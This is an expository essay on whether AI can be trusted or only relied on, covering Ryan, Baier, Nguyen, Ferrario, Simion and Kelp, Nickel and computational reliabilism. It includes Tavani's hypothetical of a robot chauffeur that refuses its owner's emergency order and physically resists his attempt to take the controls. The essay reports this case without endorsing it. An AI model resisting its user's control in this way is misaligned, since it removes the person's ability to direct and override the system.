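# Can AI be trusted, or only relied on? What philosophers say

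## Why does Mark Ryan say that AI can be relied on but not trusted?

Mark Ryan, a philosopher then at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on artificial intelligence (AI) but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill towards anyone and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Trust, in the sense that concerns philosophers, means depending on someone, such as a friend or doctor, while accepting the risk that they will let you down. Reliance is broader and means acting on the expectation that a person or object, such as an alarm clock, will perform as predicted. As AI took on work such as predicting disease, detecting insurance fraud and driving cars, governments and companies began to speak of "trustworthy AI". Philosophers began to argue over whether the phrase makes sense, and Ryan thought that it does not.

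Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the one trusted, and either can exist without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, even though she was not trustworthy.

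### Betrayal and disappointment

Much of the debate goes back to *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which the moral philosopher Annette Baier asked what separates trusting people from merely relying on them. In one of her examples, someone has poisoned food in a shop, but customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. They may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the other people in the aisles. For Baier, they have stopped relying on other people's goodwill, though they can still rely on people's habits, fear or love of profit.

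The difference between trust and reliance shows when things go wrong. Baier wrote that those who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours relied on him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his routine and not on his goodwill.

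Most philosophers now describe trust as reliance "plus some extra factor". The phrase is Katherine Hawley's, and Carolyn McLeod builds on it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry. This formula is popular partly because it doesn't specify the extra factor. Philosophers disagree about whether it is goodwill, a moral commitment, or an expectation about what the other person owes. Durán and Pozzi apply the formula to machines. A driver may call a car trustworthy, but it would be odd to demand an apology from it when the engine fails to start.

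Ryan was responding to the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. The group acknowledged that people do not usually call machines trustworthy, but it asked for trustworthiness in the technology itself, as well as in the designers and organisations behind it and the social and technical systems around it. Ryan does not object to asking this of people and organisations, but he calls the claim about the technology "far more radical" and sets out to refute it. Hatherley reports in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, made a similar objection.

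Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because the guidelines dealt with those systems and general AI was still speculative in 2020. Today's general-purpose models don't fit neatly into that category. But his argument depends on whether AI can have feelings and be held responsible, so being able to do more kinds of tasks does not by itself refute it.

### The five components

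Ryan sorts theories of trust into three families. On the rational account, the person who trusts predicts from the evidence that the other will probably perform, for whatever reason. On the affective account, the person who trusts expects the other to act out of goodwill. On the normative account, the expectation is about what the other *ought* to do, and a failure wrongs the person who trusted. Ryan then breaks trust into five components and asks which of them each account requires and which AI can meet. In the table, A trusts B to do X.

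| Component | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI meet it, on Ryan's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has confidence that B will do X | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| A believes B is competent to do X | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| B could betray A | Not required | Required | Required | No |
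| B has a particular motive | Any motive will do | Goodwill towards A | Commitment to the relationship with A | No, for goodwill and commitment |

AI can meet the first three with little difficulty. Ryan illustrates confidence and competence with a friend who promises to climb Everest. If the friend never follows through on such plans, nobody can be said to trust him to do it. If he is sincere but unfit, he is morally competent to keep his promise but not physically competent. AI systems also vary in competence, and Ryan treats their shortcomings as problems that engineers may solve in time, as they did with chess programs. Public confidence can also grow. Ryan cites a survey in which half of 1,000 US citizens said they feared AI, but replies that people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. Passengers in self-driving cars and patients in the care of robots are plainly vulnerable.

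Ryan holds that machines cannot betray anyone. When a computer will not turn on, a lift is out of order, or a dog left alone tears up the couch, the owner may be annoyed, but in Ryan's view only disappointment is justified. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a harder case, in which a future car has a humanlike robot chauffeur, "Johnny-Bot". Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, and he orders the robot to run a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise. Ryan goes further and argues that only full moral agents can betray anyone.

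That leaves the rational account, and AI meets all its conditions for trust. Ryan denies that this account describes trust at all, using an example from Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women know this and can predict his conduct and plan around it, so on the rational account they trust him. Potter and Ryan disagree. They think the women find him reliable but not trustworthy, and would be disappointed rather than betrayed if he misbehaved, because they never trusted him. Ryan concludes that the rational account describes reliance, since it doesn't distinguish this employer from a decent one.

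Ryan takes a second reason from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Competent people who look at the same record of someone's behaviour should agree on how reliable that person is, but they may still disagree about whether to trust them. People also trust others well beyond what their record supports, as when enemies who have broken past agreements sign a peace treaty. Such treaties would be hard to explain if trust were only a prediction from past behaviour.

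### Feeling and responsibility

On the affective account, which Ryan draws mainly from Baier and Karen Jones, the trusted person must know that someone is counting on them and be moved by it. Goodwill should be a leading motive, though not necessarily the only one, so a friend who keeps a secret only to stay out of trouble does not meet the standard. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet it because AI feels nothing. Engineers can program a system to detect a user's distress and produce a caring reply, and can even give it something like motivational states. But Ryan concludes that the system's decisions do not matter to it, because it cannot feel satisfaction or suffering.

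This step depends on the premise that AI has no conscious feelings, which Ryan asserts for narrow AI without arguing for it at length. The goodwill theory also has problems. People trust strangers without presuming goodwill, and a confidence trickster may rely on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. McLeod notes that Jones herself later abandoned the theory because "goodwill" covers too little if read narrowly and almost any decent motive if read broadly. The affective account alone therefore could not support Ryan's conclusion, so much depends on the normative account.

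In this sense of trust, the trusted party must understand what the other person expects, be free to refuse, and be someone it makes sense to blame. Ryan gives the example of a friend who asks for secrecy and then reveals that he has a politician locked in his basement. A trustworthy person would go to the police. The friend may feel betrayed, but revealing his secret is justified, and someone who could not weigh his expectation against the wrong would not be a proper object of trust. On this view, AI makes decisions but is not answerable for them.

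If the machine is not responsible for what it does, there may be nobody else who is. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a gap in responsibility, because their makers do not control what the machines come to do and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. Ryan replies that if an automated vehicle crashed because of a fault in its decision-making, the carmaker could not decently use the vehicle's autonomy as an excuse. Firms that sell other products must keep those products from harming people, and he thinks greater autonomy in the product does not cancel that duty. He would welcome it if liability made developers slower and more careful. His reply concerns who *should* bear responsibility, and it leaves Matthias's point about control largely unanswered. This hardly matters for the argument about trust, because the gap would exist only if the machine itself were not responsible,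 and Ryan and Matthias agree that it is not.

### "Reliable AI"

Ryan argues that calling AI trustworthy treats it as something that can answer for its actions, and developers can then avoid responsibility by pointing to the AI. The label also encourages people to see the machine as human and weakens trust between people. Ryan therefore proposes replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", or dropping the phrase, and speaking of trust only in the people and organisations who build and use the systems.

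Ryan's prediction that calling AI trustworthy will help firms escape liability is weaker than his philosophical argument. He gives no case in which the label had that effect. The carmakers he discusses were accepting responsibility, and the EU guidelines that call AI trustworthy also require mechanisms for accountability, in a passage he quotes with approval. Ryan does establish that trusting a machine gives people nothing they can enforce, though a claim against its maker might.

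Others reached similar conclusions before and after Ryan. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers, which rules out software, and adds that nobody should *need* to trust an AI system. Developers can log what code they wrote, what data they used and how they tested the result, and the law can hold them liable unless they prove due diligence. She warns that AI with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company". In medicine, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, argue that campaigns to close a "public trust deficit" are at best ineffective and at worst dangerous, because trust leaves patients exposed. They want reliance backed by strong law and regulation. Unlike Ryan, they allow that this might later lead to deserved trust. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics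 Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a 2026 paper on Singapore, treats "trust in AI" as a metaphor and recommends talking about reliability instead.

Striano and Zanzotto (2025), in *Trust and Manipulation in Generative AI*, see a different problem with trust in AI than Ryan does. They write from the standpoint of digital humanism, which treats AI systems as cultural artefacts that shape people's values and habits of thought. In their view, people have learned to trust deterministic machines, which give the same output for the same input, and have carried that habit over to generative models, which work by probability and write in a confident, humanlike voice. They say expressly that the lack of moral agency is not the problem. Their objection is that people rely on AI with the wrong expectations, and it would hold even if Ryan's distinction between trust and reliance were mistaken.

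The disagreement affects what "misplaced trust" means. O'Neill used the term for trust in people who do not deserve it, such as deceivers. Ryan thinks all trust in AI is misplaced, because AI is not the kind of thing that can be trusted. He says the same of the "quasi-trust" that Mark Coeckelbergh thinks people can have in machines that appear to them as social others. In *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, trust is misplaced when it does not match how trustworthy the particular system is. If a doctor trusts an excellent diagnostic tool, her trust is misplaced in Ryan's sense but not in the paper's. Ryan's sense therefore cannot be used to judge whether a user accepts a system's outputs too readily, which is a question about reliance that his argument leaves open.

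### Systems of people and machines

People usually deal with a company, its staff and its AI software together. In 2011, Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani used this point to argue that trust can extend to artificial agents. They borrowed Margaret Urban Walker's idea of default trust, the unreflective confidence that people in a given place, such as a city or a hospital, will behave as they should, without picking out individuals in advance. If people can trust a whole network in this way, and the network includes software agents, then perhaps they can trust the software too.

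Their example is an auction on eBay. Ryan replies that buyers trust the company to protect them from fraud and deal with people who cheat, and trust the staff who design and run the platform. They merely rely on the website to load and on the algorithms to suggest relevant products. If an algorithm causes harm, the people who failed to put safeguards in place have breached the buyers' trust. Ryan then uses another of the pair's examples against them. A passenger who gets poor service on a flight may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. But if trust and resentment are directed at the airline as a whole, they are not directed at its parts, which include the software.

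The reply works against the claim that AI inherits trust simply by belonging to a trusted organisation, but it is weaker against a more modest view. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) hold that trustworthiness belongs not to the artefact alone but to a network in which human agents still play a fundamental role. An unreliable algorithm can then make the whole network less worthy of trust, even though nobody trusts the algorithm itself. Ryan could accept this view, which would also preserve much of what the EU guidelines were meant to achieve.

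### Does the betrayal test prove anything?

Ryan's argument that the rational account describes mere reliance depends on the premise that trust requires the possibility of betrayal. Defenders of the rational account reject that premise. They think trust is a judgement of low risk, and McLeod observes that they do not try to separate trust from mere reliance. Ryan's introduction also defines trust by five characteristics, which include possible betrayal and an affective or normative motive. That definition already rules out the rational account, so the argument from betrayal assumes what it is supposed to prove.

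The examples are different, because a reader may share the judgements behind them without holding any theory. The lift and dog examples prove little, because a rational theorist can say that trust is prediction about persons. The example of the sexist employer has more force because he is a person, but it also conflicts with a view on Ryan's own side. Walker, whom Ryan lists among the normative theorists, allows that a trustworthy person may act from "fear of penalties for poor performance", which describes the employer rather well. Walker's test is whether the employer behaves as he should, and if he began to harass his staff, they would surely have grounds for more than disappointment. The example counts against the rational account only for readers who already think that motives matter.

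Hatherley, who agrees with Ryan that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, has a better pair of cases. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave home at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and relies on her doing it again so that he can burgle her house. Brendan, who is chronically ill, relies on the doctor who has supported him for 15 years. Both men predict from a track record, but hardly anyone would say that Stan trusts Jane. This contrast doesn't depend on a premise about betrayal, and it gives good reason to think that prediction is not enough for trust. Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, offer some further support. They describe trust as a combination of belief, feeling and will, so an account based on belief alone would leave out the other two. Neither point settles what has to be added to prediction. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies to Hatherley that medical AI would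 qualify under at least one established account of trust between agents.

O'Neill's example of peace treaties supports Ryan less than it seems to. It shows that trust depends on more than past behaviour, but a rational theorist can accept this, because a good risk assessment also considers the former enemy's present interests.

Trust also may not always bring the possibility of betrayal. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting misuse, in the hope that the gesture will teach responsibility. McLeod counts this "therapeutic trust" as a probable exception. Stout, in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, finds many more. If a goalkeeper trusts a defender to cover the near post and the defender misses the ball, or an author promises a journal editor a paper and doesn't deliver it, the goalkeeper and the editor have been let down but not betrayed. If the author had written the paper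 and sent it to a rival journal, the editor might well feel betrayed, because the arrangement called for some loyalty. Stout points out that Baier wrote "or at least let down", and that most philosophers who cite her ignore those words.

Restoring them makes Ryan's test harder to apply, because Tavani did feel let down by Johnny-Bot. Ryan can still say that the feeling was unwarranted because the robot could not freely have done otherwise. That may be right, but the argument then depends on responsibility rather than betrayal, which is where Ryan's case is strongest. Anyone who thinks we can trust only those who can care or answer for a failure has good reason to deny that AI, as Ryan describes it, can be trusted. Durán and Pozzi note that philosophers have based their concepts of trust almost entirely on relations between humans, with human emotions in mind, and that the alternative is to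 develop an account with AI in mind from the start.

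## Can a weaker kind of trust apply to AI?

Ryan's argument needs two premises: that trust requires goodwill or responsibility, and that AI has neither. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, find arguments with this structure throughout the critical literature. Most philosophers who think people can trust AI reject the first premise and look for a weaker condition that distinguishes trust from reliance. A few reject the second and attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI. Others accept that AI cannot be held responsible for anything, but say that its makers can.

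### Trust as not asking questions

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that people can trust a climbing rope, the ground or the calendar on their phone. Nguyen defines trusting something to do a job as having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will. Someone with this attitude immediately accepts that the thing will work and tends to dismiss doubts about accepting it. They may have checked carefully beforehand, and strong evidence can still make them question it. Beginners on a climbing wall already rely on the rope, since nothing else would stop a fall, but they keep worrying about it. In one training method, they repeatedly jump off just above their last anchor point until it bores them, then climb a little higher and do it again. In Nguyen's view, they trust the rope once they have stopped thinking about it.

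Nguyen's best evidence is a car crash in which another driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards he thought as well of other drivers' goodwill as before and relied on them just as much, but he could no longer drive without suspicion, which he describes as losing his trust. Someone who thinks trust is a judgement of risk could reply that the crash raised his estimate of the danger. The story is harder to explain for those who think trust is a belief about goodwill.

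Nguyen accepts Baier's test of betrayal but denies Ryan's premise that only full moral agents can betray anyone. People say that their memory or their shaking hands have betrayed them, and earthquake survivors say the same about the ground. He thinks this is because when people stop questioning a thing, they make it part of how they think and act. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but a sudden steering failure in a car feels worse because the driver had been using the car almost like a part of the body.

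But this kind of betrayal wrongs nobody. Nguyen says he isn't trying to make objects a target of moral criticism, and he calls the reaction alienation, which he treats as a form of betrayal or something close to it. Ryan could accept everything Nguyen says about ropes and phones and call the attitude unquestioning reliance. The account also gives odd results for people. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would appear on time, although philosophers use that case to illustrate reliance without trust. Nguyen can answer that he is describing one form of trust among several, but then he has not refuted Ryan, who had the moral form in mind.

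Nguyen's account is more useful as a warning. We usually call people gullible when they believe whatever others tell them. Nguyen extends the term to people who build each new technology into their lives without considering how it could affect them. Google can change how its search engine ranks results without users noticing, which changes what they pay attention to. That risk is the same whether or not their attitude counts as trust.

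### Stopping the checks

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò proposed a similar account in 2020, but theirs depends on whether the user plans to check the system. In what they call simple trust, a person relies on a system to achieve a goal and plans to do so without seeking more information about whether it can. They write, in a passage that Durán and Pozzi quote, "Trust involves economising on monitoring". Simple trust requires neither goodwill nor responsibility, so the account drops Ryan's first premise.

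Suppose a physician starts using a system that reads chest scans. In the first month she reads every scan herself before looking at the system's answer, and she notes each disagreement. She finds few, and a colleague usually sides with the system. By the third month she checks one scan in ten, and by the sixth she acts on the output without checking any. On this account she merely relied on the system in the first month, when she was gathering evidence about it, and by the sixth she trusts it. If she also judges the system to be trustworthy, she has what Ferrario and his colleagues call paradigmatic trust. Simple trust doesn't require that judgement, and because it is a fact about the physician, she could have it in a bad system.

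Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should require monitoring. People rely on many things they never check. By the sixth month the physician has concluded that the system is reliable and she relies on it, so it isn't clear why her attitude should also be called trust. Small changes to the example create further problems. On this account, she doesn't trust the system if the hospital orders her to keep checking, however confident she is, but she does trust it if she stops checking because the clinic is too busy, even if she still has doubts. Nguyen's account handles the busy clinic better, because a doctor who still has doubts has not stopped questioning.

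*When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a paper on clinical judgement, defends a modest form of the account. It concedes that an algorithm "holds no commitments and answers for nothing", and keeps the word "trust" for reliance with less monitoring. Ferrario himself has since changed his approach. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he drops the formula of reliance plus an extra factor and treats trust as a quantity that measures how efficiently someone relies on a system, given how much monitoring they do and what they expect to gain. All reliance then involves some trust, so the physician trusted the system a little in the first month and more in the sixth. Durán and Pozzi's question no longer arises, because there is no line between reliance and trust to explain. The change also brings Ferrario close to Ryan's practical advice, since he suspects that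 reliance will prove the more useful idea for describing how people deal with AI.

### What a machine ought to do

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, begin with the machine instead of the user. They argue that something is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and that an AI can have obligations because it has a function. A human heart ought to pump blood, and a heart that doesn't is malfunctioning. In the same way, a cancer-detection system ought to find tumours, and it is trustworthy in that respect if it is strongly disposed to find them under normal conditions. Simion and Kelp reject Ryan's first premise because they think it models trustworthiness too closely on human psychology. On their account, a self-driving car can be trustworthy or untrustworthy even if it has no goodwill.

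Simion and Kelp also considered Hawley's view that being trustworthy means keeping one's commitments. An AI's commitments might come from its design. But if designers did not build a cancer-detection system to find the most common tumours, it would still keep every commitment in its design, and on this view it would be as trustworthy as a system that finds them. Simion and Kelp think a cancer detector ought to find common tumours whatever its designers intended.

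Fei Song objected in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) that if trust differs from reliance because it opens us to betrayal, Kelp and Simion's account implies that AI can betray us, which seems wrong. Kelp and Simion reply in *Trustworthy AI* (2024) with one of Hawley's examples. A man brings spare sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can reasonably predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he doesn't owe them sandwiches, so if he stops they may feel disappointed but not betrayed. Kelp and Simion suggest that betrayal requires an expectation that someone *should* do something, not just that they *will*. An AI should do what its function requires, so in this sense it can betray us. They add that if machines cannot betray anyone, this counts against using betrayal to distinguish trust from reliance, because people often talk about trusting a well-kept car and distrusting a neighbour's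 wreck.

Their answer uses "should" in two different senses. A heart should beat, but a failing heart does not wrong its owner. Hawley's example depends on the fact that the man's colleagues would have a complaint against him if he had promised the sandwiches. A function sets a standard for good performance without giving anyone a claim against the machine. Dong-yong Choi similarly objected that having a function doesn't oblige an AI to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that the obligation applies only when the device is working in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody has installed does nothing wrong. Their reply specifies when the obligation would apply, but it doesn't show that the satnav owes anybody anything.

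The function may also be bad. J. Adam Carter gives the example of YouTube's recommender system, which the company optimises to keep people watching. It might do that perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy for keeping people watching. Their position is consistent, but this sort of trustworthiness doesn't help viewers decide whether to believe the videos.

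Song proposes instead that the AI need only be reliable, while the people and institutions around it must be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine works. This is a good point, and it applies to anyone who hopes to certify a hospital or welfare office by inspecting each part separately.

### Whose obligations?

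Philip Nickel's 2022 account, as Durán and Pozzi describe it, allows for trust in AI but places the obligations on its designers and developers. A physician gives an AI discretionary authority when she lets it answer, within limits, a question that she would otherwise have answered herself or left open. One such system estimates which patients will need intensive care after surgery. The physician predicts that the system will work and also thinks that it ought to, given its purpose. For Nickel, handing over authority with both expectations amounts to trust, and the physician trusts the designers and developers "through the AI application". Nickel therefore agrees with Ryan that AI cannot be held responsible for anything, but he rejects the assumption that we can trust only what can be held responsible.

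The obvious objection is that this is just trust in the makers. Viehoff says that if you feel betrayed by the engineer who designed your phone, you were trusting the engineer and not the phone. Margit Sutrop accepts that conclusion and holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the "individuals and institutions who are responsible for developing, deploying and using AI". *Ethics of AI in Medicine* likewise treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting its designers or users. Sutrop does not reject any of Ryan's premises, and her conclusion is close to his.

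Durán and Pozzi doubt that trust in AI reduces to trust in its makers, because systems that learn can behave in ways their makers did not foresee. In Nguyen's simpler example, a climber with an old rope asks what that rope has been through, not whether its manufacturer meant well. Similarly, honest and careful developers may produce a system that fails on one hospital's patients. A physician therefore can't decide whether to accept a particular output just by trusting the makers. The makers may still be responsible for the system, since a company can have a duty to test and watch its product even if it can't foresee each mistake.

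Nickel's account has one advantage over Sutrop's in that it considers the physician's own decision to hand over authority, which Nickel thinks has moral weight in itself. A physician might trust the developers completely and still be wrong to let their system decide who gets a bed in intensive care.

### A little agency

Georg Starke and his colleagues, in *Intentional machines*, challenge Ryan's second premise by attributing agency to AI in a weak sense that involves no beliefs or desires. They borrow the example of the Berlin key from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Its owner cannot take it out of the lock without locking the door, so the key helps to enforce the rule that the door stays locked. They count the key as a minimal agent, and so they also count an AI system, which can adapt to its surroundings and affect them. On this view, physicians can assess the system's reliability, competence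 and intentions. If its results discriminate against some patients, physicians have less reason to trust its intentions.

Melvin Chen argued in 2021 that AI has "derived intentionality", because it is a product of human intentions. Chen thinks AI can also be "trust-responsive", meaning disposed to prove reliable when others trust it.

Durán and Pozzi doubt that such thin agency can support the expectations that go with trust. On Ryan's normative account, trust requires someone it makes sense to blame, and it makes no sense to blame a key. If keys count as agents, agency also does little to distinguish AI from other equipment. When a medical system discriminates, calling its intentions bad adds little to calling its results bad, and it may draw attention away from the people who chose the training data.

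### Ryan's premises and the models of 2026

Ryan had in mind systems whose responses engineers had programmed. Developers now train general-purpose models on huge amounts of data, then adjust them with feedback, so nobody writes the individual responses. Agents built on these models carry out long tasks with software tools and choose steps that no user specified.

Ryan's claim about motives therefore needs restating. He allowed that engineers might program something like motivational states, but today's agents pursue goals in ways that nobody spelled out. An agent may work differently if a user tells it that a lot depends on the result, and this resembles what Chen calls trust-responsiveness. Ryan would now have to say that the agent is not moved by concern for the user because nothing matters to it, which is a claim about consciousness rather than programming. A caring reply is poor evidence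 for or against that claim, because the model was trained on human writing.

The normative account also requires that the trusted party be free to refuse. It is easy to say that a machine following its programming lacks that freedom. To say the same of a trained agent, Ryan would need a separate argument that it lacks the kind of control or understanding that makes blame fair.

Other premises don't depend on how engineers build the system. Whether trust requires goodwill or responsibility is a question about trust itself, so developing new models won't settle it. Ryan's claim that AI cannot be held responsible also still holds, at least in practice, because an agent that deletes a file can apologise but cannot pay compensation or lose a licence.

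Some of Ryan's allies make the stronger claim that calling AI trustworthy is a category mistake. Zanotti and colleagues compare the alleged mistake to giving colours to numbers. But numbers will never have colours, whereas Song's goodwill view allows that a future AI with the right kind of agency could be trustworthy. If so, the claim that AI cannot be trusted is partly about present systems, and someone has to keep checking it. In 2023, Zanotti and colleagues assumed without checking that existing systems have no motivations, and they called AI with full moral agency a conjecture.

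The replies to Ryan need updating too. Simion and Kelp's account works best for a system with one job, but a general-purpose model may both draft contracts and comfort lonely people. They could assess it separately for each task, but it is unclear what gives the model a function in a task its makers never planned for. Nickel's account fits agents rather well, because people who let an agent send emails or spend money give it discretion. For Ferrario, the question becomes how much to monitor, since checking every step of a long task would use up the time the agent was meant to save.

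### Is the dispute only about a word?

Viehoff approaches the debate through conceptual engineering, which asks which concept would be best for people to have, as well as what a word already means. Astronomers made a similar choice in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Viehoff sets four tests for a concept of trust: it should separate trust from reliance, explain why trusting can be rational and how it helps people cooperate, make sense of how people feel when trust fails, and account for distrust.

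Viehoff then compares theories that limit trust to agents with theories that extend it to things, supposing at first that everyone uses the same concept and knows it. Neither kind is clearly better. The first captures how people motivate each other, since knowing that someone is counting on you can be a reason to do what they expect. The second captures the difference between using a tool warily and building it into your life. Betrayal does not decide the matter either, because trust can fail without it. A teacher whose student misses an appointment is annoyed rather than betrayed, so failures of trust may have only an unwelcome surprise in common.

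If Viehoff is right, much of the dispute is about what "trust" means. Ryan, Ferrario and Nickel could watch the same physician use the system for six months and agree on how accurate it was, how often she checked it and whom she could sue, but still disagree about whether she trusted it. Zanotti and colleagues propose treating trust in people and trust in AI as separate notions with a shared core, which would at least stop the two sides from arguing with different meanings in mind.

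The choice of word can still matter, because users who talk of trusting AI may keep expectations that make sense only for people. Pepijn Al shares Ryan's worry that companies would then seem less responsible for their products. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al opposes talk of trusting AI, although he thinks the standard case against it is open to counterarguments, such as that people already trust animals and institutions. Viehoff does not find the worry about responsibility decisive and sees a drawback to giving up the word. If AI is not the kind of thing that people can trust, they cannot distrust it either. On Hawley's view, distrusting people means thinking that they have a commitment and declining to rely on them to meet it. Without this vocabulary, users would lose a familiar way of complaining about a machine. Surveys and experiments, rather than conceptual analysis, could show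 which effect is larger.

Even if philosophers agreed on how to use the word "trust", they would still disagree about responsibility. Ryan, Nickel and Sutrop all assign responsibility to people, while Starke's and Chen's proposals leave unclear where it lies. A hospital needs to know whether the developer, the physician or the hospital itself is responsible when an AI system misses a tumour.

The physician who had stopped checking by the sixth month may have had good grounds or may have been lucky. She can't use Nguyen's or Ferrario's definition to find out which, because people can stop questioning a bad system as easily as a good one. Simion and Kelp say what would make the system trustworthy, but she would still need evidence to tell whether it is.

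## Is a good track record enough to justify believing an AI's output?

The physician who stopped checking her chest-scan system can judge it only by how often it has been right, because nobody can follow all the calculations behind a single reading. Philosophers who study computer simulations faced this problem before machine learning became common. Their main proposal, computational reliabilism, is that a belief based on a computer's output is justified if the process behind it is reliable, even when nobody can inspect the steps.

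### Steps that nobody can check

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person doesn't know everything in it that bears on the result. Sometimes the person can learn what is missing, but a process is *essentially* opaque to people if human limits make that impossible. Humphreys thought this was true of much computational science. The computations run too fast for a person to examine each step. Slowing them down would in principle solve this, but scientists use computers because they need the speed.

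In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) treat the steps of a computation as the steps of an argument for its result. The machine may discard these steps too quickly for a person to access them, or the person may have access but no time to check them all. An engineer who knows the hardware could account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but not for every step of a large simulation.

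A sceptical problem arises if people are justified in believing a result only when someone can check the steps. Nobody can check the steps of most simulations, so nobody would be justified in believing what those simulations show.

### Reliability instead of inspection

Durán and Formanek deny that anyone has to check the steps. They adapt process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, a belief is justified if a person holds it because of the results of a reliable computer simulation. One correct result does not make a simulation reliable. Goldman compared reliable processes to a reliable espresso machine, whose next cup is likely to be good too, whereas a bad machine may produce one good cup by luck.

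Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this leaves out much of what scientists do, since researchers work hard to show that their methods can be relied on. They therefore add a second step: anyone who uses a method to vouch for a simulation must also have reasons to think that the method is reliable. They name four sources of such reasons:

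- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves the model's equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build different models of the same thing and see whether the results agree.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Researchers learn which techniques have worked in earlier projects and which have not.
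- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether a result is plausible. This is weak evidence by itself, but climate scientists depend on it heavily because they have little data for validation.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, which Marco Ajelli and his colleagues compared in 2010. One represented individual people and their contacts in detail, while the other divided the population into geographical areas linked by travel. Both predicted nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak, but the second predicted a 5 to 10% higher share of people infected. Ajelli's team traced this difference to the second model's simpler assumption about how people mix.

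Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers are justified in believing the simulations' results about timing. But the team had given both models the same starting conditions, and a mistake in those could have caused the same error in both. Agreement between models is good evidence only to the extent that the models are independent, and it can't replace a comparison with a real epidemic.

### From simulations to machine learning

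The 2018 paper was about simulations, which usually implement a model that scientists already understand. A machine-learning system finds its own patterns in data, so there may be no such model to verify it against. Durán's chapter *Beyond Transparency* (2026) extends the theory to these systems with three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and the handling of data. The second is scientific practice, including whether the system draws on sound concepts and expert knowledge. The third is other people's scrutiny of the outputs.

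The use of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, is an example of that scrutiny. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could leave some patients more vulnerable to viruses such as herpes. The researchers accepted this limit, and further laboratory tests supported their original finding.

Durán writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but also depends on how the system would perform across an appropriate range of cases. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos and reported that it could tell criminals from non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the network had not simply memorised the photos. Durán still denies that the network's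 output could justify calling someone a criminal, because the network used only facial features and had no connection to what researchers know about crime.

A defender of track records could reply that this one was never good, because the network had sorted only one collection of photos. That doesn't show it can identify criminals in the general population. On either view, the percentage means little unless we know which cases it covers.

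### Which process?

Computational reliabilism faces what epistemologists call the generality problem. People can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, and the description affects how reliable the process seems. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure medicine, and the chatbot searches the web before it answers. Suppose also that the underlying model is right on 95% of all questions, 88% of medical questions, and 97% of medical questions when it can search. All three figures describe the process behind her answer, and computational reliabilism has no rule for choosing which one counts. The narrowest description, the model answering this question on this occasion, doesn't help because it covers only one answer, which is either right or wrong and doesn't amount to a track record.

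IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched local doctors' judgement. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the process also includes the user. A rescue robot may display "door, 100%" when its camera detects a door. A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. For the patient, reliability depends largely on whether she mentions her kidney disease or would notice if the answer ignored it.

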